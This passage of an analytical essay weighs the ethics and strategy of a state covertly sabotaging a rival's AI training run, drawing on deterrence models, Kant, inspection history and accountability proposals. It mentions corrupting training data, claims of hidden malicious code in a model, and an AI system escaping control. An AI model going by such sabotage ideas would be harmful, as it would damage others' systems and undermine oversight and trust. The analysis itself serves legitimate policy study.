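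Critics also question how much sabotage could achieve. MIRI thinks that it would delay a project more often than stop it, and that a delay is unlikely to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will. In the model above, if V rises from 100 to 1,000, State B will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is at least 98 percent. The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly. Root's 2026 game for RAND cannot show whether sabotage deters, because it has only one round and an attack therefore cannot influence a later decision.

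Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a rival who refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and escalating attacks would show how seriously others took the danger. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would dare to carry out such threats against a nuclear power. Secrecy adds to this doubt, because if State B discovered that State A had hidden a small attack for fear of retaliation, State B would have less reason to believe that State A would risk a larger one.

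Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later tried to quantify the whole argument, using China as the attacker and the United States as the target. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show how an outcome that depends on several fairly likely steps can itself be unlikely. State A's four-month delay would fall short of the six months required at the second step.

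Delaney also mentions a tactic that depends on disclosure. China might claim to have planted hidden malicious code in an American model, whether or not it had, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes.

### Hiding the method, the author and the reasons

The operational arguments support different kinds of secrecy.

| Argument | Hiding the method | Hiding the author | Hiding the reasons |
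|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and access | Yes, while State A may use the method again | Yes, before the attack | Only details that would expose a source or give warning |
| Control of escalation | Little support | Yes, by not admitting the attack in public | Yes, while State B might retaliate |
| Political and legal costs | Little support | Yes, if the secret lasts | Yes, especially if the reasons are weak |
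| Deterrence | Yes | Possibly, but State B would not know whom to bargain with | No |

Only the wish to avoid political and legal consequences gives a government grounds to hide its reasons indefinitely. Such secrecy helps it most when those reasons would not persuade anyone. If State A had good evidence of a grave danger, it could lose by staying silent because it would give up the chance to convince other states and to tell State B what to change.

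Publishing its reasons would often reveal that State A was the attacker, which could justify waiting to publish until the risk of retaliation had passed. But the reasons do not always have to come from the attacker. In 2008 American officials showed publicly why the Syrian reactor was dangerous and said that Israel had bombed it. Israel did not admit the attack for another ten years.

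## How secret sabotage affects trust between rivals

State A and State B may one day both want to limit dangerous AI projects. Each would then have to trust the other to keep to the limit, and a history of hidden attacks would make that harder. Kant thought that some secret methods damage trust so much that a state may not use them even in war. This objection is separate from his publicity test and does not depend on what would happen if State A announced its policy.

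### Kant's ban on "infernal arts"

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* opens with six preliminary articles, the conditions states must meet before a lasting peace is possible. The sixth forbids a state at war to commit hostile acts that would make mutual trust impossible afterwards. Kant's examples are using assassins and poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason in the enemy state. He then adds spying, and calls such methods "infernal arts". In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, the larger work that contains *The Science of Right*, he also rules out snipers who ambush individuals and the spreading of false reports. His argument has five steps:

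1. States have no court above them, so in war each uses force to assert what it takes to be its right.
2. Unless one side is to exterminate the other, they must eventually make peace.
3. They can make peace only if each keeps some trust in the other's character while they are still fighting.
4. The infernal arts destroy this trust, and states that adopt them in war go on using them in peacetime.
5. States must therefore never use them.

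Kant requires governments to obey this ban immediately and in all circumstances, though he allows them to delay carrying out some of the other articles, such as the abolition of standing armies.

Kant does not mention sabotage, but State A might still use methods on his list. Bribing one of State B's engineers comes close to inciting treason, and making a working chip report a fault is a kind of false report. State A is also at peace with State B, so it is already doing what Kant feared in the fourth step.

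### How spying can support trust

Recent critics of Kant think the fourth step, a claim about how governments behave, is wrong about spying. They argue that governments keep agreements largely because they can check on one another, so moderate mistrust can help if it leads them to check. Christopher Baker argued in a 2003 law review article that spying can supplement official inspections, and that leaders negotiate more readily when they can find out whether a partner is misrepresenting its forces. Raphael Bitton cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each chose not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

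The critics also cite Berlin in the 1950s. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, told the Soviets that Britain was preparing to tap telephone lines in their part of the city. The critics argue that the taps, and the Soviets' knowledge of them, reassured each side that the other was not about to attack. Neither government had planned this, so the case shows only that spying can reassure rivals.

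Kant's later views make his ban on spying harder to defend. He allowed states a right of prevention in the state of nature, and a government can hardly use that right responsibly unless it can find out what its neighbor is preparing. State A could make the same argument for spying on State B's project.

### Why sabotage is different

Spying can reassure a state that a rival's project is safe. If State A's spies learned that State B tested its models carefully and planned to stop short of the dangerous level, State A would have a reason to leave the project alone, and State B would benefit from having been spied on. Sabotage has no such benefit, because State A attacks after it has already judged the project a threat, and the attack does damage whether or not that judgment was right. Sabotage can also make the judgment harder to check. If State A corrupts the training data, later tests will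 show only how the sabotaged model behaves.

Sabotage also makes spying less reassuring. State B often cannot tell whether an intruder came to spy or to sabotage, so if it expects sabotage, it has to treat every spy as a possible saboteur. It will then try hard to keep out all spies, including those whose reports might have calmed State A.

Kant's critics defend only some of the infernal arts. They cite William Tobey, who warned in 2012 that killing nuclear scientists in Iran could make a negotiated solution less likely by increasing hostility and mistrust inside the nuclear program. State A's attack would probably cause less anger because it injures nobody.

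A wartime deception is a better precedent for State A. During the Second World War, the Allies used a double agent to feed Germany false information, which led it to shorten the range of its rockets and spared part of London. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that Kant's ethics can permit this. She draws on Seana Shiffrin, who holds that you may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, since the lie takes away only what he needs for the murder. But Shiffrin also holds that you may not send a thirsty murderer away from a well, even to save the victim, because he needs water for innocent purposes too.

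A frontier AI model is more like the well. State B's army might use it, but its hospitals and businesses might too, and ruining the training run would take it away from all of them. Also, Germany was already firing rockets at London, whereas State B has attacked nobody. The precedent would fit better if State A sabotaged a system built only to guide weapons in an attack already under way.

### When a training run fails

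Once State B expects hidden sabotage, it will be more likely to blame sabotage for ordinary failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that one training run in five fails badly by accident and that sabotage always causes a bad failure. If State B judges before a run that the probability of sabotage is s, and the run then fails badly, the probability that sabotage was the cause is s ÷ (s + 0.2 × (1 − s)).

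If State B puts s at 1 percent, a failed run raises its suspicion of sabotage only to about 5 percent, and its engineers will probably look for a faulty chip. Now suppose the engineers have discovered one of State A's earlier attacks, so State B puts s at 20 percent. The same failure then makes sabotage the more likely explanation, at about 56 percent, even if State A has since given up sabotage.

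State A could hardly prove its innocence, because it would issue the same denial if it were guilty. Another state, State C, might also be responsible. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible. State B might then retaliate against State A for an accident or for State C's attack, and State A, knowing it was innocent, would see the retaliation as unprovoked aggression.

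Secrecy inside State A adds another risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows the worry from nuclear security that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word". Only a few officials would know about a covert program, so State A's diplomats might sincerely promise to leave State B's projects alone while a team of saboteurs was still attacking them. If State B found the team, it would probably conclude that the diplomats had lied.

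The United States and China already exchange accusations that neither accepts. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation uses one model's outputs to train another, so the alleged conduct would be covert taking, not sabotage. China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The exchange came shortly before planned talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, which were expected to cover AI.

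The closest Chinese officials have come to complaining about AI sabotage is a complaint about attacks on other infrastructure. In August 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of attacking China's National Time Service Center and of placing tools in Chinese networks that could later be used for large-scale destruction. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Lin's complaint that the American side has never responded. If the Chinese government believes the accusation, it has a reason to suspect the United States when a training run fails, even if the accusation is false.

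Chinese scholars have also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons on which much of this debate rests. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) warn that a Cold War framework oversimplifies the international situation by leaving out everyone except the two main rivals. They do not single out sabotage, but their warning applies to State A and State B, because State B's engineers would have more than one foreign government to suspect.

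### Inspectors in Iraq and Iran

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM had to verify that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid what it could and tracked the inspectors' movements. According to a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum, a UN team began using US-supplied equipment in February 1996 to eavesdrop on the Iraqis and find out how they were hiding things.

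UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, but the journalist Barton Gellman later reported a second one, which used the remote cameras that monitored Iraqi sites. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes how American technicians, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hid antennas in the monitoring equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The technicians were gathering information unrelated to banned weapons.

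Newspapers exposed both operations in early 1999. According to another Arms Control Association report, information gathered through UNSCOM had reportedly helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. American officials replied that they had spied only to help the inspectors, *Time* reported in January 1999. That may be a fair defense of the first operation, but not of the hidden antennas.

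Iraq had already barred the inspectors after the December bombing, before newspapers published the revelations, so Vest and Madsen (1999) went too far in writing that the revelations "killed UNSCOM". The Washington Institute blames Iraq's long obstruction. But the revelations probably made inspections harder to restart. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness* quotes a *New York Times* report from January 1999 that they were already "dimming" the chances of the inspection system. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. Even then, their head, Hans Blix, could not rule out spies on his team and promised to order any off it, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

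The case also limits how far spying can be defended. A state can use a satellite to reassure itself about another state without involving anyone else, but when spies use inspectors as cover, admitting inspectors becomes risky.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA followed the sabotage in June 2021 of a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel for the attack, then removed the IAEA's four cameras from the site. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that in October Iran told the agency it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called this allegation "simply absurd", and Daily Sabah (2021) noted that Iran had offered no evidence for it. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran blames Israel for terrorist attack on Kharaj city centrifuge parts plant* (2021), Iran's nuclear chief had instead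 claimed that the saboteurs targeted the cameras, and hinted that Israel wanted to damage Iran's relations with the IAEA.

Iran may have been looking for an excuse to limit monitoring. It had suspended the more intrusive inspections in February, four months before the attack, and was bargaining over the 2015 nuclear deal. But the sabotage gave it a better excuse, and the IAEA went without cameras at Karaj for about six months. To end the dispute, the IAEA agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera, with inspectors present, before it installed new ones (IAEA 2021). Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, judged that the agreement averted a crisis that could have derailed the nuclear talks.

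State B would have more to fear from inspectors than Iran did. A camera on a wall cannot easily damage a centrifuge, but a device that monitors AI chips may have to connect to the computers that run the training. If State B had once caught State A sabotaging those computers, it would have good reason to refuse the device.

### Could the threat of sabotage bring in inspectors?

Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to make governments more willing to accept inspection. If rivals will sabotage any project they cannot inspect, a state may prefer to let them inspect its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that measures letting rivals see each other's projects could lay the groundwork for a verified agreement, but it leaves open how governments would get from threats to such an agreement.

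The threat of sabotage gives State B a reason to accept inspectors only if accepting them makes sabotage less likely and State B can tell that it does. State A can pair an open threat with a promise to leave inspected projects alone. If State A attacks in secret, however, State B cannot know whether admitting inspectors has helped. If a training run failed a month after the inspectors' first visit, State B might well blame them, since they had just seen the building and met the engineers.

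The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defense against a state seeking complete power. Their defense covers a threat that State B knows about, but State A has made no threat.

Secret attacks also give State B a reason to hide its project. Barnett and Scher point out that a system of mutual threats needs AI projects secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. They propose early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centers in bunkers or submarines, and suggest that governments could track the location of all AI chips. After an attack, State B would want to move its data centers into bunkers and would worry that revealing its chips' locations would help an attacker choose targets.

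But Kant may have overestimated how much trust an agreement needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verification can let countries coordinate even when they deeply distrust each other. The United States and Russia did so under the START nuclear treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes similar monitoring for AI, using outside auditors and special hardware that protects each side's secrets.

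Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method of detecting harm before it happens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying claims about AI systems as an unsolved technical problem. Until researchers solve it, inspectors may need closer access to software and staff, which a state would be reluctant to give to a rival it suspects of sabotage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues that mistrust prevents credible verification, and that mutual hacking makes everyone's systems more fragile.

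Drawing on past agreements, State A could let State B's experts take apart a sample of any monitoring device, as the IAEA did with its camera, and each state could promise to let the other observe its projects but never alter them. State A would have to stop its sabotage first, because if State B found one device that had been tampered with, State B could remove all of them.

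## What outside review would catch, and who is owed reasons

Inspectors would check whether State B's project was dangerous, and somebody could also check State A's decision to attack it. State A's leaders might be honest and careful and still be wrong about State B. If they attack in secret, nobody outside their government can correct them.

### Standards, information and consequences

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) defines accountability as an arrangement in which some people have the right to hold an agent to a set of standards, enough information to judge whether the agent met them, and the ability to impose consequences if it did not. Both sides must also broadly accept the standards and the right of those people to judge the agent.

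State A therefore cannot describe its sabotage as holding State B accountable. Grant and Keohane exclude unilateral force from their definition of accountability, and State B never accepted State A as its judge. Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which always operates after an act, from checks and balances, which stop an agent from acting alone. An American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. The two overlap in practice, because an official who expects punishment may behave better beforehand.

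If State A hides only its reasons, other governments can still punish it, but they cannot tell whether it had good evidence. They would have to treat careful and reckless attacks alike, so State A would gain nothing from being careful. If it hides that it carried out the attack, they can judge the damage but may punish the wrong country or nobody. If it hides the attack itself, nobody can apply any agreed standards because nobody knows there is anything to judge.

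Secrecy matters more for a powerful state than for most organizations. Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold the powerful to account: superiors, supervising bodies, funders, courts, markets, peers and public reputation. A great power has no superior or funder and often resists international courts. Only its peers and its reputation affect it consistently, and both depend on widely available information. Grant and Keohane thought sanctions were the weak point of accountability and information might be the easiest part to supply, since outsiders usually publish what an organization will not. With covert sabotage, both information and sanctions are hard to supply.

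### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that State A's analysts examine 1,000 suspected projects, of which 50, or 5 percent, are dangerous. The analysts flag 90 percent of the dangerous projects, which is 45, and wrongly flag 10 percent of the 950 harmless ones, which is 95. Of the 140 projects they flag, only 45, or about 32 percent, are dangerous.

The analysts are right nine times out of ten, yet about two-thirds of their warnings are false, because there are 19 harmless projects for every dangerous one. State A will never have 1,000 projects to examine, but the same odds apply to a single project. If its leaders know only that good analysts have flagged State B's project, the project is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

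Suppose a second group, equally accurate and fully independent, reviews the 140 flagged projects. On average, it confirms 40.5 of the 45 dangerous projects and only 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. The share of confirmed projects that are dangerous rises to 81 percent, but the second group also wrongly clears 4.5 dangerous projects that the analysts had caught.

Most of this gain disappears if the second group relies on the same sources. Reviewers who read the same spy's reports will tend to repeat the analysts' mistakes. If they always agreed with the analysts, the share would stay at 32 percent, although State A's leaders could say that two agencies had reached the same conclusion. If they copied the analysts' verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the share would rise only to 45 percent. An ally that gets its intelligence from State A is therefore a poor reviewer, and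 a neutral country whose scientists have visited State B's laboratory would be a better one.

The result also depends on the 5 percent, which is the hardest number to know. If half of all suspected projects were dangerous, about 90 percent of those flagged by a single review would be dangerous. Leaders who already believe that most rival projects are dangerous will see little need for a second opinion, so reviewers should question that belief as well as the evidence about State B.

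### When any of several states can attack

State A is probably not the only government watching State B. Suppose the project is harmless, but five states could each sabotage it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a threat. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one attacks is about 41 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula for the chance that at least one agent errs as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one agent errs and N is the number of agents. The problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, resembles an auction in which the winner is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Nobody in their model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too low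 as too high. A bad decision becomes likely because the most mistaken agent can act without the others.

The outcome changes greatly if the states must agree. The figures below assume that each state also recognizes a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and that the states' errors are independent.

| States that must agree | Chance of attacking a harmless project | Chance of attacking a dangerous project |
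|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

If any one state could act and only 5 percent of suspected projects were dangerous, about eight in nine attacked projects would be harmless. Requiring all five states to agree almost eliminates these mistakes, but it gives each state a veto, so a single wrong judgment protects a dangerous project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A majority rule avoids nearly all errors of both kinds, but real governments share some sources and prejudices, so they would do worse than the table suggests.

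Secrecy makes the curse harder to notice. If the other four states decide that State B's project is harmless, they do nothing, and State A can't tell whether they examined it at all. State A can then attack without learning that it would have lost a vote.

Bostrom and colleagues offer a remedy that works without communication. Before acting, an agent should assume that it is the most alarmed of everyone who could act, and so demand stronger evidence. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates the value of acting to be above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. State A could use this reasoning in secret, although it would have to guess how many other states were capable of the attack.

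An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), sums up another remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". State A could go on believing that the project was dangerous but leave the decision to whatever institution had the authority to make it. This is easier to ask of its officials than agreement, because they would not have to change their minds.

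The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one of the historical examples in the 2016 paper. He realized in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could cause a huge explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. State A's leaders would also be acting on fear of a rival's secret work.

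*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who act without society's consent often do good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, since a majority can be wrong for a long time. But it does little to justify a secret attack. State A's attack would be hidden, so others could not learn from it as they can from an open dissenter, whether he turns out to be right or wrong.

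### The search for Iraq's weapons

In 2002 and 2003 the United States government said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and gave destroying them as its main reason for invading. According to *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005), the Americans then found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq, and no sign that it was still trying to build nuclear ones.

The world learned of this error because the United States had said publicly what it expected to find, and once its forces occupied the country, everybody could compare the prediction with the result. If it had secretly sabotaged a suspected weapons plant instead, officials might have gone on believing that the plant had made weapons and counted the operation as a success.

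The other two parts of accountability worked badly. Before the invasion, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate, but it invaded anyway. Grant and Keohane note that governments had no firm consensus on what would have made the attack legitimate. They also found that the United States was largely immune from sanctions, because it controlled great resources and its public did not turn against leaders whom foreigners criticized.

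The United States did suffer some consequences for invading Iraq in 2003. Other countries had paid about 80 percent of the cost of the Gulf War of 1991, which had Security Council approval. The 2003 invasion had no such approval, and in the early stages the United States was paying over 80 percent itself. The American Interest judged that the disaster had made it "close to impossible" to win agreement, even among Americans, for another preventive war. This loss of trust would make it harder for the United States to persuade others of a real danger, but the public failure also gave them good reason to be careful about American claims. If State A makes a mistake in secret, other governments get no such warning and may trust its next claim more than they should.

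### A contract before the attack and a penalty after it

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the political philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a way to give outside review some force. They argue that preventive war can be justified only within an institution that protects vulnerable countries from unjustified attack without ignoring the risks of doing nothing. They had open military action in mind, but State A's sabotage is preventive too.

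Under their scheme, a state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. State A could do this without revealing any operation, because the contract would set out standards and procedures but name no target. The contract would be an international form of second-order publicity, in which the policy is open and the individual attacks are secret. The need for secrecy would prevent State A from signing only if it wanted to hide the policy as well.

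State A would next have to present its evidence to the Security Council, but doing so would warn State B, which could then move its computers or look for the intruder. If the two rivals were the United States and China, State B would also have a permanent seat on the Council and a veto. State A could use this procedure only if it showed the evidence to a smaller group.

After the attack, an impartial body would investigate whether State A's claims had been accurate and its actions proportionate. The body would need to know about the attack, so State A would have to report it. State B would then have to let the reviewers into its laboratory, which it might do if it expected them to clear its name.

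The reviewers would have a harder task than the people who searched Iraq for weapons, because the sabotage left the model unfinished and State A feared what the finished model would do. But they could test the last version State B saved before the sabotage, read its plans for safety testing, and find out whether State B had really refused inspection. They could then say whether the facts behind State A's forecast were true, even if they never settled the forecast itself.

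If the findings went against State A, it would pay a penalty. Buchanan and Keohane foresee that a strong state might refuse to pay, so they suggest that it deposit assets beforehand in escrow, where a third party holds them until the dispute is settled. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in the 1981 agreements that ended their hostage crisis. The cost of a four-month delay would also be easier to calculate than the cost of a war. If several states had deposited money, the third party could compensate State B without naming the attacker, though State B would still have nobody to question.

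The scheme also penalizes states that wrongly oppose an attack. If State C blocked action against a project that later proved dangerous, it would be answerable for what it had said in the project's defense. This should make governments more reluctant to object for selfish reasons. But if State A kept an attack secret from State C, it could not fairly blame State C for failing to support it.

### Delay, leaks and vetoes

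Review takes time, and State B might finish its system before the reviewers reached a decision. Buchanan and Keohane accept that waiting has drawbacks. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then the threat was harder to avert. State A's position is easier in one respect, because data centers take a long time to build and a training run lasts weeks or months. Reviewers could study most of the evidence before the run began. If new evidence left State A only a few days to act, it could attack and send the reviewers its file at the same time, so that they would at least review the attack afterward.

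State A would also worry about leaks, which sealing the evidence would partly address. Before attacking, State A would write down its evidence and forecast and deposit the sealed file with a neutral body. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone with the file can compute but that doesn't reveal the file's contents. If State A later rewrote the file to fit what had happened, the hash would no longer match. Sealing would make it hard for State A to misstate what it had believed, but it would not prevent a mistaken attack, because no outsider would read the file in time.

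To prevent an attack on a harmless project, State A would have to show the evidence to a few foreign reviewers it had cleared to see secrets. They could read the file in a secure room and report only whether the evidence met the standard in the contract. If three reviewers judged independently with 90 percent accuracy and the majority decided, they would approve an attack on a harmless project only about 3 percent of the time. They would do worse if they saw only State A's file, so they would need to be free to question its analysts and use what they knew from elsewhere.

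A small group is also less likely to leak the secret. If each reviewer had a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the risk of a leak would be about 6 percent with three reviewers and about 45 percent with thirty. State A might still try to give security clearance only to its friends. The contract could prevent this by having State A clear a long list of experts and letting the other signatories choose reviewers from it.

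The UN Security Council set a precedent for having an outsider review secret evidence. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to hear from people who said that it had wrongly listed them as terrorists. As ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost got governments to give her information, and by 2013 she had removed 26 people from the list. But those people could find out that they were listed and complain, whereas State B may not know that anyone has attacked it.

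Vetoes are harder to deal with. The political scientist I. L. Claude compared the Security Council's veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. Buchanan and Keohane would keep the veto for decisions to attack but not for the later review. The Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the reviewers' appointment, their report and any penalties as procedural matters, which need nine votes out of fifteen and allow no veto.

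Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 proposal would let an attacker take its case to a coalition of democratic states if the Council blocked the attack. They later changed their minds. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, which is mainly about humanitarian crises, they warn that members of such a coalition might pursue their own interests while claiming to help others. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as an alliance against them. It would be an even worse judge of AI projects if State A were the United States and State B were China. Many of its members would be American allies, and some would rely on American intelligence, so their agreement might add little to State A's own judgment.

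The later paper describes a useful safeguard for any such body. States that doubt the need for an attack must be able to question those that want it, and an independent body must afterwards compare the answers with what it finds. State A's reviewers could do the same on a small scale if one of them had the job of arguing for State B.

Even a perfect review procedure would leave a moral objection. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to Buchanan and Keohane, objects that review does not show that a country is liable to attack merely because others expect it to commit aggression. This is correct, because reviewers can make State A's forecast more accurate, but State B still has not done what was forecast. The objection has less force against a four-month delay that injures nobody than against an invasion, but State A would still have to justify imposing that delay on State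 B.

### Explaining an attack within two weeks

Buchanan and Keohane later made a less demanding proposal for drone strikes, which governments also carry out alone and often without explanation. Just Security's *It's Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime* summarizes their proposal. They thought a binding treaty among the major powers was not yet politically feasible, so they proposed an informal arrangement that states could strengthen over time. Governments would meet in an assembly, a council would represent groups such as the Red Cross, and an ombudsperson would investigate complaints.

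Where feasible, a state would get authorization before a strike. In any case, it would have to offer a plausible public rationale within two weeks and submit to the ombudsperson's investigation. The main penalty for ignoring the rules would be a worse reputation.

Two weeks is a reasonable limit for a drone strike, because people nearby know that something exploded. For slow sabotage, it is harder to say when the two weeks should start. If they started with the first corrupted data, State A would have to reveal the operation before it had done much damage, so they would have to start when the damage stopped or State B discovered the sabotage. But State B might be angriest then. State A could give the ombudsperson its reasons within the two weeks and publish them once the risk of retaliation had fallen. American officials judged that this took seven months after Israel's strike on Syria.

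The ombudsperson would also need the power to examine State A's records without waiting for a complaint. This power is less necessary for drone strikes, because somebody usually complains when a missile kills people. State B's engineers, however, will not complain about sabotage that they mistake for a faulty chip.

### To whom does State A owe an explanation?

A reviewer can receive State A's reasons on behalf of other people, but who those people are depends on the model of accountability. Grant and Keohane describe two. Under the delegation model, those with power are accountable to the people who gave it to them, which in State A's case means its own citizens. Under the participation model, they are accountable to the people their actions affect, who in this case live mostly in State B.

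The argument that State A owes reasons only to its own citizens rests on their special relation to their government, which makes laws they must obey, taxes them and acts in their name. They may also suffer if State B retaliates. State B's people obey a different government, which has a duty to protect them and can complain on their behalf. On this view, State A should explain itself to its own voters or their legislature, and diplomats should handle its dispute with State B.

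The opposing view is that a state owes reasons to everyone it coerces. If citizens deserve reasons because the state coerces them, then State B's developers deserve them too, since State A has overridden their decision about what to build. A defender of the narrower view can reply that a state governs its citizens all their lives, while State A interfered with the developers once. But someone can owe an explanation for a single act of coercion against a person he does not govern, as a man does if he locks a stranger in a room for an hour.

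Foreigners may need reasons more than citizens do. Citizens have elections and a constitution to restrain their government, and Grant and Keohane point out that these sources of legitimacy are missing when states "exert coercive effects on noncitizens". They add that even democracies will treat foreigners with bias. State A's voters might approve an attack that kept their companies ahead, but State B's developers couldn't infer from that approval whether the attack was fair.

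The wider view is therefore the stronger one, provided that State A owes reasons only to those it coerces. The view would become unworkable if State A owed reasons to everyone it affected. Grant and Keohane note that anyone who buys gasoline could then claim a part in the decisions of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. OPEC raises the price of fuel for drivers, but it does not coerce them.

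Buchanan and Keohane take a position between the two views, in which a government may give some priority to its own nation but must respect everyone's basic human rights. Banta (2018), a critic of such schemes, calls them "cosmopolitan preventive war" because they start from the equal moral worth of all human beings. State A could accept Buchanan and Keohane's position and still explain itself to its own citizens first and in more detail, as long as State B's people eventually received reasons too.

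State B's developers have the most direct claim to reasons, and they are also most likely to know whether State A was mistaken. They could point to a safeguard that its spies had missed. Novak contrasts the modern demand to include as many interests as possible with Kant's idea of reasoning from a universal point of view. State A's officials could try to reason in Kant's way without consulting anybody, but that would not reveal the safeguard. The developers need enough detail to answer the charge against their project, even if the charge is true, just as a guilty suspect is entitled to know what he is accused of. State B's other citizens, who lose the use of the model, need a more general explanation.

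State A has not coerced third countries, but they could suffer if State B's system escaped control or if the attack started a war. They have a good claim to help decide how strong the evidence must be and to hear what the reviewers found, though not to see every secret in the file.

No institution gives them that role now. Grant and Keohane argue that there is no global public with the authority to judge the powerful, and that weak countries lack the means to hold strong ones to account. A contract like Buchanan and Keohane's could give some of them a share in the decision by letting them sign it, help choose the reviewers and provide some of their own. A small country with no AI industry might make an especially useful reviewer, since it would have no project of its own to protect.

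## Democratic control of covert action at home

No group of states has yet signed a contract like the one Buchanan and Keohane propose. For now, members of State A's own legislature have the best chance of any outsiders to question its leaders. The United States is the best-documented example, because Congress has put its rules for covert action into a public statute. Suppose State A is the United States and its president wants to secretly ruin State B's training run.

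### The president's finding

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Delaying a frontier AI project would affect economic conditions and probably military ones, so secret sabotage by the CIA fits the definition. Because the definition depends on the government's intention, an operation is still covert action if it becomes an open secret within a week. An attack that the president means to announce falls outside the definition, however much damage it does.

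Before covert action begins, the president must approve it in a written finding. The finding must state that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. It must also name every agency that will fund the action or participate significantly, and say whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will help. In an emergency the president can decide first, but officials must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve action that has already happened. No finding can authorize a breach of the Constitution or of an American statute.

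These rules work best against officials who act without the president. The next section of the code forbids any agency to spend money on covert action until a finding exists. If a CIA team sabotaged State B's AI project on its own initiative, it would be breaking the law, and the president could not make the sabotage legal by signing a finding afterward. A finding also records the president's decision, so investigators would later know whom to question.

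A mistaken president is harder to stop, because the statute sets no standard of evidence. The president does not have to show that State B's project is probably dangerous, that the danger is near or that diplomacy has failed. The action only has to be "necessary" to support a foreign policy objective, and the president chooses the objective. If the objective is to keep American companies ahead, sabotage unrelated to safety could qualify.

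### What Congress learns

Normally the president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. The agencies must then keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and hand over material the committees request, such as the legal basis for the action. These rules also apply to cyber capabilities used in a covert action (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Agencies can withhold some information, because these duties apply only as far as they are consistent with protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters.

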